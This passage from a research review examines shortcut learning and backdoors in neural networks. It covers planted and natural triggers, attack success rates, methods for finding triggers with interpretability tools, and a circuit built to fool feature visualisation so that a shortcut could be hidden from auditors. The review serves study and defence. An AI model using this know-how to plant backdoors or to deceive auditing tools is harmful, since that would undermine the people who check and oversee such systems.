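In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. They measure bias by comparing a network's reliance on a cue with the statistically best classifier's reliance on it, so sensible use of an informative background doesn't count as bias.

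In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each was a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even if its colour was the less reliable clue.

The researchers then used the landbirds and waterbirds, where the bird matched the label in 99% of training images. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy. This is good evidence that a background's size and colour contribute to its influence.

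These experiments separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of size. The circle and the square both carried their information in colour, so neither was a simpler kind of cue, and size made the difference. In DSprites, colour and shape covered the same pixels, so the network can't have relied on colour because it filled more of the image. A painted wall has both advantages, because it is large and its colour can be read from a single pixel.

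Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased, unlike the model in the two-weight example, probably because of noise. The cues in their experiments were imperfect, so there was a single best setting of the weights, and at that setting a cue three times as strong gets a weight a third as large. The two-weight example has no exceptions, so many settings classify everything correctly, and the cues' strengths determine which one training finds.

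They also proved that a simple linear network is unbiased, while one with a layer that sets negative sums to zero favours the more available of two equally predictive cues. They measured bias by how the learned function changes shape when a cue is scaled, so a network that counts as unbiased could still weight one cue three times as heavily as the other. The proof also assumes very little scatter within each class. Lim and colleagues argue that this assumption is risky for real data, and in their own linear networks scatter is what produces the bias.

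### Features that exist before the task

Developers often build a new network from one already trained on another task. CNNs trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and corridors, learn to detect walls and floors because these help identify the scene. If developers reuse such a network to find furniture, it already has a wall feature, and training only has to give that feature a weight. The agent in the recoloured rooms started in a similar position, because wall colour was easy to read from its frozen encoder.

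Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks, given two equally predictive features, usually came to represent the one that was easier to read from the network before training. This supports the idea that a head start matters, but the work did not directly test wall detectors.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report both an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its internal activity. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the order of learning was only part of the reason.

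The feature a network learns fastest isn't always the one it ends up representing most strongly. In images of coloured, textured shapes, plain CNNs represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have extra connections that carry information past some layers, learned colour fastest and shape slowest, but represented shape most strongly. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. These networks had to report every feature, so the results don't show which one they would have used as a shortcut.

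### Colour and shape in the maze

Poor visibility, and not only simplicity bias, may explain why maze agents sometimes followed an object's colour instead of its shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied an agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They found that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

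They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and an agent receives these as separate grids of numbers. It can find a yellow line using either grid. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When the researchers offered agents a red line and a green line on black, the agents split roughly evenly between them, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

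Part of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Neither channel is simpler than the other, so simplicity can't explain which one an agent used. The choice depended on the random seed, whereas in the DSprites experiments the networks favoured colour in run after run.

### CNNs and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets every patch use information from all the others, while a CNN's early filters cover only small neighbourhoods. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) trained both designs, along with fully connected networks, on images with a small white patch whose position depended on the class. When they tested the networks without the white patches, CNNs lost the least accuracy, fully connected networks lost more, and vision transformers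 lost the most. Higher learning rates made the drop in accuracy larger.

A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, which makes the position of a patch hard for it to use as a cue, so this ranking may not hold for wall colour. The paper is also inconsistent about transformers. According to its abstract, those without position information are especially prone to shortcuts, but in its results section, those with position information did worst.

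*XAI-Units* (2025) trained a small CNN and a small vision transformer on shapes whose backgrounds either predicted the label or didn't. It evaluated them with attribution maps, which are weaker evidence than a conflict test. When the backgrounds didn't predict the label, more than 90% of the CNN's attribution lay inside the shape, but when they did, much of the attribution moved to the background.

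Training can matter as much as design. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared transformers trained on ImageNet with and without labels, and found that the training method strongly affected how much they relied on features outside the object. Of these cues, plain colour is the closest to a painted wall. The best comparison for colour is still the one by Scimeca and colleagues, in which the ResNet and the vision transformer both relied on colour almost completely.

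## When does a background cue amount to a backdoor?

If a network gives a wall's colour more weight than the object in front of it, anyone who can repaint the wall can change the network's answer. A planted backdoor, a trigger that someone deliberately trained the network to respond to, gives an attacker similar control. Calling a background cue a backdoor could therefore mean that the cue can be used to control the network's answers, or that someone deliberately trained the network to respond to it.

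### Two measures of a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, as *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines it, is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class, which is the answer the attacker wants. If x is an image, y its true class, x′ the same image with the trigger added and t the target class, then

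clean accuracy = P(f(x) = y)

attack success rate = P(f(x′) = t), for images with y ≠ t

The condition y ≠ t leaves out images for which the attacker's answer would be correct anyway.

An effective backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this is possible only if the trigger is rare, because the network can't give both the correct answer and the attacker's answer on an image that contains the trigger.

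Planting a cue doesn't always create a backdoor. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make pictures useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. The researchers changed one pixel in every training image, using the same position and colour throughout a class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified only 15.56% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. The network had learned the planted shortcut and misclassified most images without it, whereas a network with a backdoor would have classified those images well.

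### Jeans as a trigger

Triggers in research are often patterns edited into images, but everyday objects can also be triggers. Staging photographs with such objects is slow, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched two existing collections for suitable objects in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022). Open Images has about 1.7 million pictures, with labels for the many objects in each. ImageNet normally has one label per picture, so the researchers used another network to label the other objects.

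The researchers represented each collection as a graph, with a point for every kind of object and a line between two kinds that appeared together often enough. They looked for triggers among the central points, which were connected to many others. One measure of centrality counts the shortest paths between other points that pass through a given point. For each candidate, the researchers looked for a large group of classes that often appeared with the trigger but seldom with one another, so that a network would not confuse the trigger with another object. They kept groups of at least five classes, each with at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. The triggers they found included jeans, chairs and wheels in Open Images, and chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet. Jeans, for example, appeared with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards.

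The photographs were natural and already contained the jeans. But the researchers chose the trigger and the classes, labelled the photographs containing the trigger as a target class, and made these photographs a fifth of the training data. A picture of a skateboard and a pair of jeans might therefore be labelled "horse". The table gives average results for ten-class datasets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Trigger images sent to target, no backdoor | Trigger images sent to target, backdoor |
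|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 79% | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 70% | 0% | 58% |

The zeros show that the objects appearing together did not create the backdoor without the false labels. "Natural" therefore describes the photographs, not the link the network learned. The backdoors were weaker than hand-staged ones. In an earlier experiment with a bright sticker as the trigger, the network reached 89% accuracy on clean images and classified 84% of trigger images as the target class.

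Jeans would be a poor trigger in practice because they are common. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as "human hand" because they could easily appear in a picture by accident and set off the backdoor. The same objection applies, less strongly, to jeans and chairs.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for backdoors that had arisen without false labels or any other tampering. They count a change to the input as a backdoor if the network is otherwise accurate, the same change makes the network assign most images of one class to a target class, and a person would still classify the changed images as before. This definition applies whether or not anyone planted the backdoor.

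The researchers downloaded 56 normally trained models and used optimisation to search for such changes up to a set size. They found at least one in every model and 315 in total. In VGG16, a standard CNN, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.82% of ImageNet's validation images to the target class. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of test reviews.

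Tao and colleagues built triggers using three networks and tested them on networks with different designs trained on the same data. Most triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This suggests that the links come largely from the data.

The total of 315 depends on how strictly one applies the condition about people. One type of trigger replaces half of the image with part of another, and it worked 99.95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 networks. A person shown such an image might also name the wrong half. The small patch in VGG16 is much better evidence of a fault because it leaves nearly all of the original image visible.

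### Triggers and features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. In one of their supporting examples, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Networks trained on these pictures tended to label other things "cat" when a hat appeared on them.

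A similar dataset could have come from people who like to photograph their cats in hats. If an attacker and an innocent photographer can produce the same images with the same labels, their datasets differ only in their history, and examining one can't reveal which of them made it.

Two of their other examples involve no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". These examples show that ordinary features can work like triggers, but neither cue is clearly spurious, because the photograph does contain a tennis ball and deer do have antlers. The feeder that makes networks predict "hummingbird" is a better example of a spurious cue.

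The argument is most convincing when the labels are correct, as they were for the cats. A person can see that the label "horse" is wrong for a photograph of a skateboard. But seeing the error requires knowing what horses look like, which is itself an assumption about the data, and nobody can check millions of labels by hand.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore add an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a network's average score for the given label on images with a certain feature, when exactly k of its training images had that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more such image:

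s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise the breed much better, but one more photograph with grass in it changes little. A feature is strong when one more image containing it has a large effect. An effective trigger must be strong at some point, because a small number of images takes the network from ignoring it to following it. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in the same number of images.

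They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks on random parts of the data for each. In seven versions, estimated strength separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost perfectly. The eighth had so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller parts of the data solved this.

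The method finds strong features, whether or not anyone planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger. *EX-RAY* (2021) tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones, on the basis that natural triggers usually consist of strong features of the target class, such as the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. This could distinguish a beak from a coloured patch, but it may not work for a bird feeder, which nobody planted as a trigger but which isn't a feature of the bird.

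### Patterns that people can't see

We can't always settle such cases by looking at the cue and deciding whether it belongs to the object, because networks also use predictive patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reported this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

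The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

In a stricter version, they altered all the images of a class toward the same wrong class and labeled them as that class, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that accompany real cats in ordinary photographs, and the network had learned to use them even though the visible shapes didn't match the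 labels.

A network can lower its loss by using such a pattern just as well as by using a tail or an ear. A patch that looks meaningless to a person may therefore contain much of what the network has learned to treat as evidence. Tao and colleagues suspect that their natural backdoors come from low-level features like these, which different networks learn from the same data.

It is less clear whether these patterns are spurious. They predicted the labels of new images, but those images came from the same collection as the training set, so the patterns may not hold elsewhere. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether people would use such patterns in their own classifications if they could recognise them.

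Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. A trigger that optimisation finds in a normal network could exploit either a predictive pattern or a blind spot. Tao and colleagues' triggers worked on several networks, so blind spots peculiar to one network probably don't explain them.

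### The wall and the feeder

An adversary can also exploit a shortcut. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the network learns to associate soccer fields with schools. It may then make an ordinary error and mistake a base that happens to have a soccer field for a school. But an army that knew about the association could build a soccer field to disguise a base.

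The table compares a typical shortcut with the two kinds of backdoor.

| | Shortcut | Natural backdoor | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A link in the training data, usually unintended | A link in the training data, unintended | Someone introduces the link on purpose |
| Cue in normal data | Common, usually alongside the right object | Varies, but rarely seen with other objects | Rare or absent |
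| Overrides the object | Sometimes | Usually | Almost always, by design |
| Who knows | Often nobody, until a test separates cue and object | Nobody, until someone searches for it | The attacker |

The green wall doesn't fit neatly into any column. Hoftijzer and colleagues linked colour to room on purpose, as an attacker would. But the wall also resembles a typical shortcut, because every training house had a green bedroom and the agent's success in ordinary houses depended partly on the colours.

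Reese and colleagues propose a measure that helps to show how far such a cue overrides the object. For inputs of one class y, it compares the error rates under two values, z and z′, of some attribute Z that doesn't affect the correct answer:

P(error | Z = z, Y = y) − P(error | Z = z′, Y = y)

The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes with the attribute. Hoftijzer and colleagues met that condition by repainting the same houses. Repainting the target's room raised the error rate by 38 percentage points. This figure includes every kind of failure, whereas an attack success rate would count only the episodes in which the agent went to the wrong room because it was green. That rate can't be calculated from the reported success rates. The colour had a strong influence, but it did not override everything else, since the agent still found some of its targets.

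The bird feeder is closer to a backdoor. Nobody planted its link to hummingbirds, but the link seems to have gone unnoticed until Neuhaus and colleagues searched the network's features. Feeders were at least partly visible in about 30% of the hummingbird training images. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are about equal in size, that is roughly 3 in every 10,000 training images. This is about as rare as a planted trigger needs to be, and the network's overall accuracy hardly depends on the feeder.

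The evidence doesn't include an attack success rate for the feeder. The misclassified photographs of bees on a feeder suggest that it can make a network answer "hummingbird" when another object is present, but bees are small, and Neuhaus and colleagues had selected photographs that fooled the networks. A better test would add a feeder to many clear pictures of dogs, cars and chairs and count how often the answer changed to "hummingbird". If the answer usually changed, the feeder would be a natural backdoor by Tao and colleagues' definition.

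### One phenomenon or two?

Recent work on how networks learn triggers supports treating shortcuts and backdoors as one phenomenon. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports an experiment on a network with a simple branch alongside its deeper main branch. Under five attacks, the simple branch followed the trigger more often than the main branch early in training, although it was less accurate on clean images. The paper attributes this to simplicity bias, which is also a leading explanation for why networks prefer colour to shape. The trigger is easier to learn because it looks similar in every poisoned image, while the clean images of a class vary.

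Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found natural backdoors across the code language models they tested. The triggers were ordinary names in the code that happened to accompany a label in the training data. The researchers describe these as shortcut cues the models had learned, and attribute them more to bias in the dataset than to the training procedure. If backdoors and spurious correlations have the same cause, remedies for one might work for the other. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests adapting methods for each problem to the other, but notes that only a few studies have approached backdoors this way.

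There is also evidence that backdoors differ from background cues, starting with their strength. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, trained thousands of networks with and without planted triggers. Reese and colleagues searched some of its traffic-sign classifiers for patches that would act like triggers. The planted triggers worked almost every time. Apart from patches that recreated a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

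This seems to conflict with the finding that the patch fooled VGG16 on 94% of images. One likely reason is that many of the TrojAI networks were trained to resist small adversarial changes, which would also make natural triggers harder to find. The difference in strength may therefore depend on how developers train a network as well as on whether someone has tampered with it. Chen and colleagues also found that natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones but still strong enough to be a threat.

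Planted backdoors may also differ from natural triggers inside a network. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports that a planted backdoor in two language models depended on less than 4% of the model, and that this part overlapped little with the parts responsible for normal behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that inputs with natural triggers were hard to separate from clean inputs in the models' internal representations. Together, these findings would suggest that natural triggers are part of a network's normal processing, while planted backdoors are added to it. But the studies used different models and methods, and neither examined backgrounds in images. A planted trigger made from a familiar object, such as a hat, might well rely on features the network also uses for ordinary recognition.

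The remaining disagreement is about intent. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan", because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the network. The distinction matters to a buyer who suspects a supplier of tampering, but a high attack success rate doesn't prove tampering, since normal training can produce one too. The distinction matters much less to someone deciding whether a network is safe to use, because an attacker who finds a natural trigger can exploit it just as they would a planted one.

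## Can interpretability tools find the cue a network uses?

An attacker has to find a natural trigger before exploiting it, and a developer would like to find it first. Interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network responds to and how it reaches its outputs, might help. How much they help depends on what the user already knows. A user who suspects that a robot finds beds by their green walls can check that one idea, but if the network passes every test and the user has no particular suspicion, they have to search for the cue among everything in the images.

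### What each tool could reveal about a wall

The simplest attribution map scores each pixel by the gradient

A_p = ∂f_c / ∂x_p

where f_c is the network's score for class c and x_p is the brightness of pixel p. Other versions cover or alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. If a map of a bedroom is bright over the wall, the network probably uses something about the wall, but the map doesn't show whether it is the colour, the texture or the line where the wall meets the floor. Maps can also understate large surfaces. Suppose each of 10,000 wall pixels adds 0.001 to the score for "bedroom" and each of 500 bed pixels adds 0.01. The wall contributes twice as much as the bed in total, but each bed pixel is ten times as bright on the map.

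Feature visualisation generates images, so it needs no photographs. If the network has learned to associate green walls with bedrooms, the image for "bedroom" might be full of green. It might also look like static, as Filan's images did.

A probe tests whether wall colour can be read from a layer's activations, but not whether the network uses it. A related method, TCAV, finds the direction v in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "green wall", and calculates how the class score changes in that direction:

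sensitivity = ∇f_c(h) · v

where h stands for the layer's activations. This comes closer to measuring use, but someone has to supply the concept.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two pictures of the same room, one with green walls and one with red, and saves the activations of one part of the network from the green run. The researcher then repeats the red run with the saved activations inserted. If the answer changes to "bedroom", as in the green run, that part carries the effect of the colour. However, the researcher must already have thought of varying the colour.

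Of these tools, only feature visualisation needs neither an image that contains the cue nor a guess about what the cue is.

### Rediscovering planted triggers

It is hard to tell whether a tool has found the right cue in an ordinary network, because nobody knows which cue the network uses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so they knew which cues the tools should find. Four backdoors were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were triggered by a style, such as redrawing the whole picture in the texture of jellybeans. The last four were triggered by an ordinary object already in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The researchers altered about one training image in 3,000 for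 each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution tools on images that contained the patches, and measured how well each tool's map matched the patch's true location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. Only one tool, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the network's output. On the benchmark's website, they describe the results more mildly, writing that some tools do better than the edge detector, "but not by much".

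The attribution tools were also given images containing the trigger, which a developer usually wouldn't have. An attribution map divides the credit for an output among the parts of a given image, so it can't mark a fork if no image contains one. A developer's clean images do contain walls and floors, so a map can mark those.

Synthesis tools construct an input that makes the network give the target answer, so they don't need an example of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine of them. For each trigger and tool, 100 people saw ten images the tool had produced and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly, averaged over the triggers of each kind. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

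| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, which reconstructs small triggers | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier method, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier method, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN method, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN method, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
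| Adversarial patch, optimised pixel by pixel | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patches from an adjusted image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patches from a retrained image generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE, which searches real photographs | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The Fourier and CPPN methods differ only in how they represent the image while optimising it, but the Fourier method was useless here and the CPPN method was fairly good. The best tools used either real photographs or an image generator, which keeps the results looking like real things. SNAFUE first synthesises patches that fool the network, then searches for photographs that produce similar activations inside it.

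People were best at identifying the object triggers, although the network followed those least reliably. Objects produced the target answer in 31 to 43% of cases, compared with 82 to 100% for patches and styles. So a strong link between a trigger and the target answer wasn't enough to make the trigger easy to find, and a recognisable picture seems to have mattered more. The quiz format may also have contributed, because the options were words for objects and pictures for patches and styles.

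None of the triggers was a wall or floor. A floor is a familiar thing, like a fork, but like a style, it covers much of the image and has no distinctive outline, so we can't tell from these results how well the tools would reveal one. Casper and colleagues warn that real debugging may be harder than their test, since planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's output. The people taking the quiz also chose from eight options, one of which was always right.

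### Better tools, and a clean network for comparison

A follow-up competition invited new tools for the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that an entry by Yun and others set a new record on the quiz. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) without multiple-choice options. The five entries got 15 of the 20 answers right. Four entries found the chair, although it made the network answer "coho salmon" only 17.6% of the time. The organisers take this as encouraging evidence that such tools can be practical for finding combinations of realistic objects that make a network fail, but styles remained hard to find.

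Two entries identified all four secret triggers, and both compared the backdoored network with a clean one. One was TextCAVs, a version of TCAV that takes its concepts from words. It measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of concepts and kept those to which the backdoored network was much more sensitive.

This comparison works less well for a shortcut, because other networks trained on the same photographs have probably learned it too. Neuhaus and colleagues, for example, found that four networks misclassified the same pictures of empty feeders. If both networks learned the shortcut, subtracting one's sensitivity from the other's would remove the signal the developer was looking for.

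### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared confirming a cue with discovering one. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding an artificial cue to one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding the cue to images of other classes changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

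The researchers tested four kinds of attribution map, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On images containing the tag, maps of the networks that relied on it resembled a map of the tag alone, with average scores between 0.47 and 0.88. But maps of networks that ignored the tag scored nearly as high, between 0.41 and 0.81. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether the network used it. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the cue was known.

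Adebayo and colleagues then simulated a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. They conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem, but their figures are less decisive. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. However, a user could not have worked out from the difference that a hospital tag was responsible.

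An attribution map of a test image can't show a cue that is absent from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images. In its experiment, a patch appeared in training pictures of sheep, and the method assigned the patch more importance as the network relied on it more.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. People who weren't warned about possible cues gave networks that relied on one a median rating of 4 if they saw only the predictions, and 3 if they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the networks. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the networks, giving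 them a median rating of 2.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain information that people fail to notice. Instead of asking people, they trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether a network relied on an artificial cue. For each of three cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. Using attribution maps, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time on new networks trained to recognise the shapes in 3D Shapes. It did about as well on images that had no cue and belonged to a class the cue had never accompanied. On DSprites, its accuracy was between 72 and 83%.

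So the maps do contain information about the cue, at least in simple images. But the classifier was trained on maps from 140 networks, half of which relied on the same cue. A developer would have to know the cue already to assemble such a collection.

### Visualisations that mislead

Feature visualisation avoids the need for an image that contains the cue, but the synthetic image may have little to do with how the network treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two are completely unrelated. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. It did so with 99.49% accuracy. A unit A in the modified network then behaves as follows:

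A(x) = F(x) if x is a photograph

A(x) = D(x) if x is a synthetic image

Researchers can manipulate a unit's visualisation using a decoy that they choose freely. They made one unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

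The circuit is much like a backdoor triggered by the synthetic image. A dishonest supplier could use such a circuit to hide a shortcut from an auditor. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted backdoors are infeasible to detect even with full access to the weights.

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for similar problems in unmodified networks. In the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to that class's visualisation as to photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity increased only in the later layers. In a ResNet-50, 156 channels (a channel is the grid of outputs from one filter) were inactive on every ImageNet training image, yet their visualisations looked as meaningful as those of other channels. Such a channel could produce a convincing picture of a tiled floor while contributing nothing to the classification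 of photographs.

The researchers also proved that feature visualisation can't reliably predict a network's behaviour without strong assumptions about the network. But they don't consider the method a "dead end", and suggest designing networks whose visualisations are more trustworthy. The backdoor benchmark offers some support for this view. Visualising the output neuron with the CPPN method helped 62% of people recognise the patches, in a network that had backdoors but wasn't built to fool the tool.

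### Inside the maze agent

One researcher tried to find out why a maze agent like the one Koch and colleagues trained heads for the corner. This agent was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the upper right. The researcher compared the network's activations on two mazes that differed by a single piece of wall, which changed the route to the cheese from up to right. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out. Across these mazes and rotated copies of them, its total activity was above 35 when the route led up and below 11 when it didn't.

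Channel 73 had the same relationship with moving right. The researcher placed the agent at junctions where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, and kept the cases where the channel was very active. When the cheese was in its usual area, it was to the right in 98% of cases and the agent went right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98% of cases, but in 65% it was heading for the corner and away from the cheese. Someone who studied the channel only in training mazes could reasonably have labelled it "the cheese is to the right".

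The researcher then put the cheese in the bottom right corner and set channel 121 to zero. Over 1,000 mazes, the agent found the cheese 52% of the time, up from 40%. This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but not that it detects the corner, since the agent seldom needs to go up in those mazes and any change that discouraged upward moves might have helped. Several other channels also seemed to favour particular directions, and the altered agent still failed in nearly half of the mazes, so the behaviour probably doesn't depend on only one channel.

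### Scoring neurons by where they look

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, asked whether a network keeps its spurious features in separate neurons, which would make them easy to find and remove. One of their tasks was to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. In training, nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers gave each neuron near the output a spurious score:

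sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [ Σ(bᵢⱼ ⊙ mⱼ) / Σbᵢⱼ ]

For image j, bᵢⱼ marks the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important to neuron i, mⱼ marks the pixels that belong to the spurious cue, and ⊙ keeps only the pixels in both. The score is the average share of the neuron's important area that lies on the cue. Someone has to outline the cue first, so the score can only confirm cues that people already suspect.

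In a ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded almost entirely to the coloured patch, some to the lesion, and many switched between the two depending on the image. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%. The researchers also removed connections throughout the network to eliminate its response to the patch. The network then did about equally well with and without a patch. But its accuracy on malignant lesions without one fell from 57% to 49%, so the connections that represented the patch must also have helped it recognise cancer.

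The score doesn't necessarily reflect how heavily a network relies on the cue. On the skin images, a vision transformer had a lower average score than the ResNet, 0.23 compared with 0.40, but it was right on only 16% of the malignant lesions with a patch. Its neurons' important areas were more spread out, which lowers the score regardless of how the network uses the information. Retraining only the ResNet's final layer on balanced data changed how that layer combined the neurons, and this raised accuracy on the network's worst group from 37% to 71%, while the average score stayed almost the same.

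### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons mix several features, combinations of neurons may separate them better. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies a vision-language model's false alarms about hazards on construction sites, uses this version:

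z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the layer's activations, and z gives the strength of each dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k = 32 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make ĥ as close as possible to h. Researchers then look at the images that activate an entry most and try to name what those images have in common.

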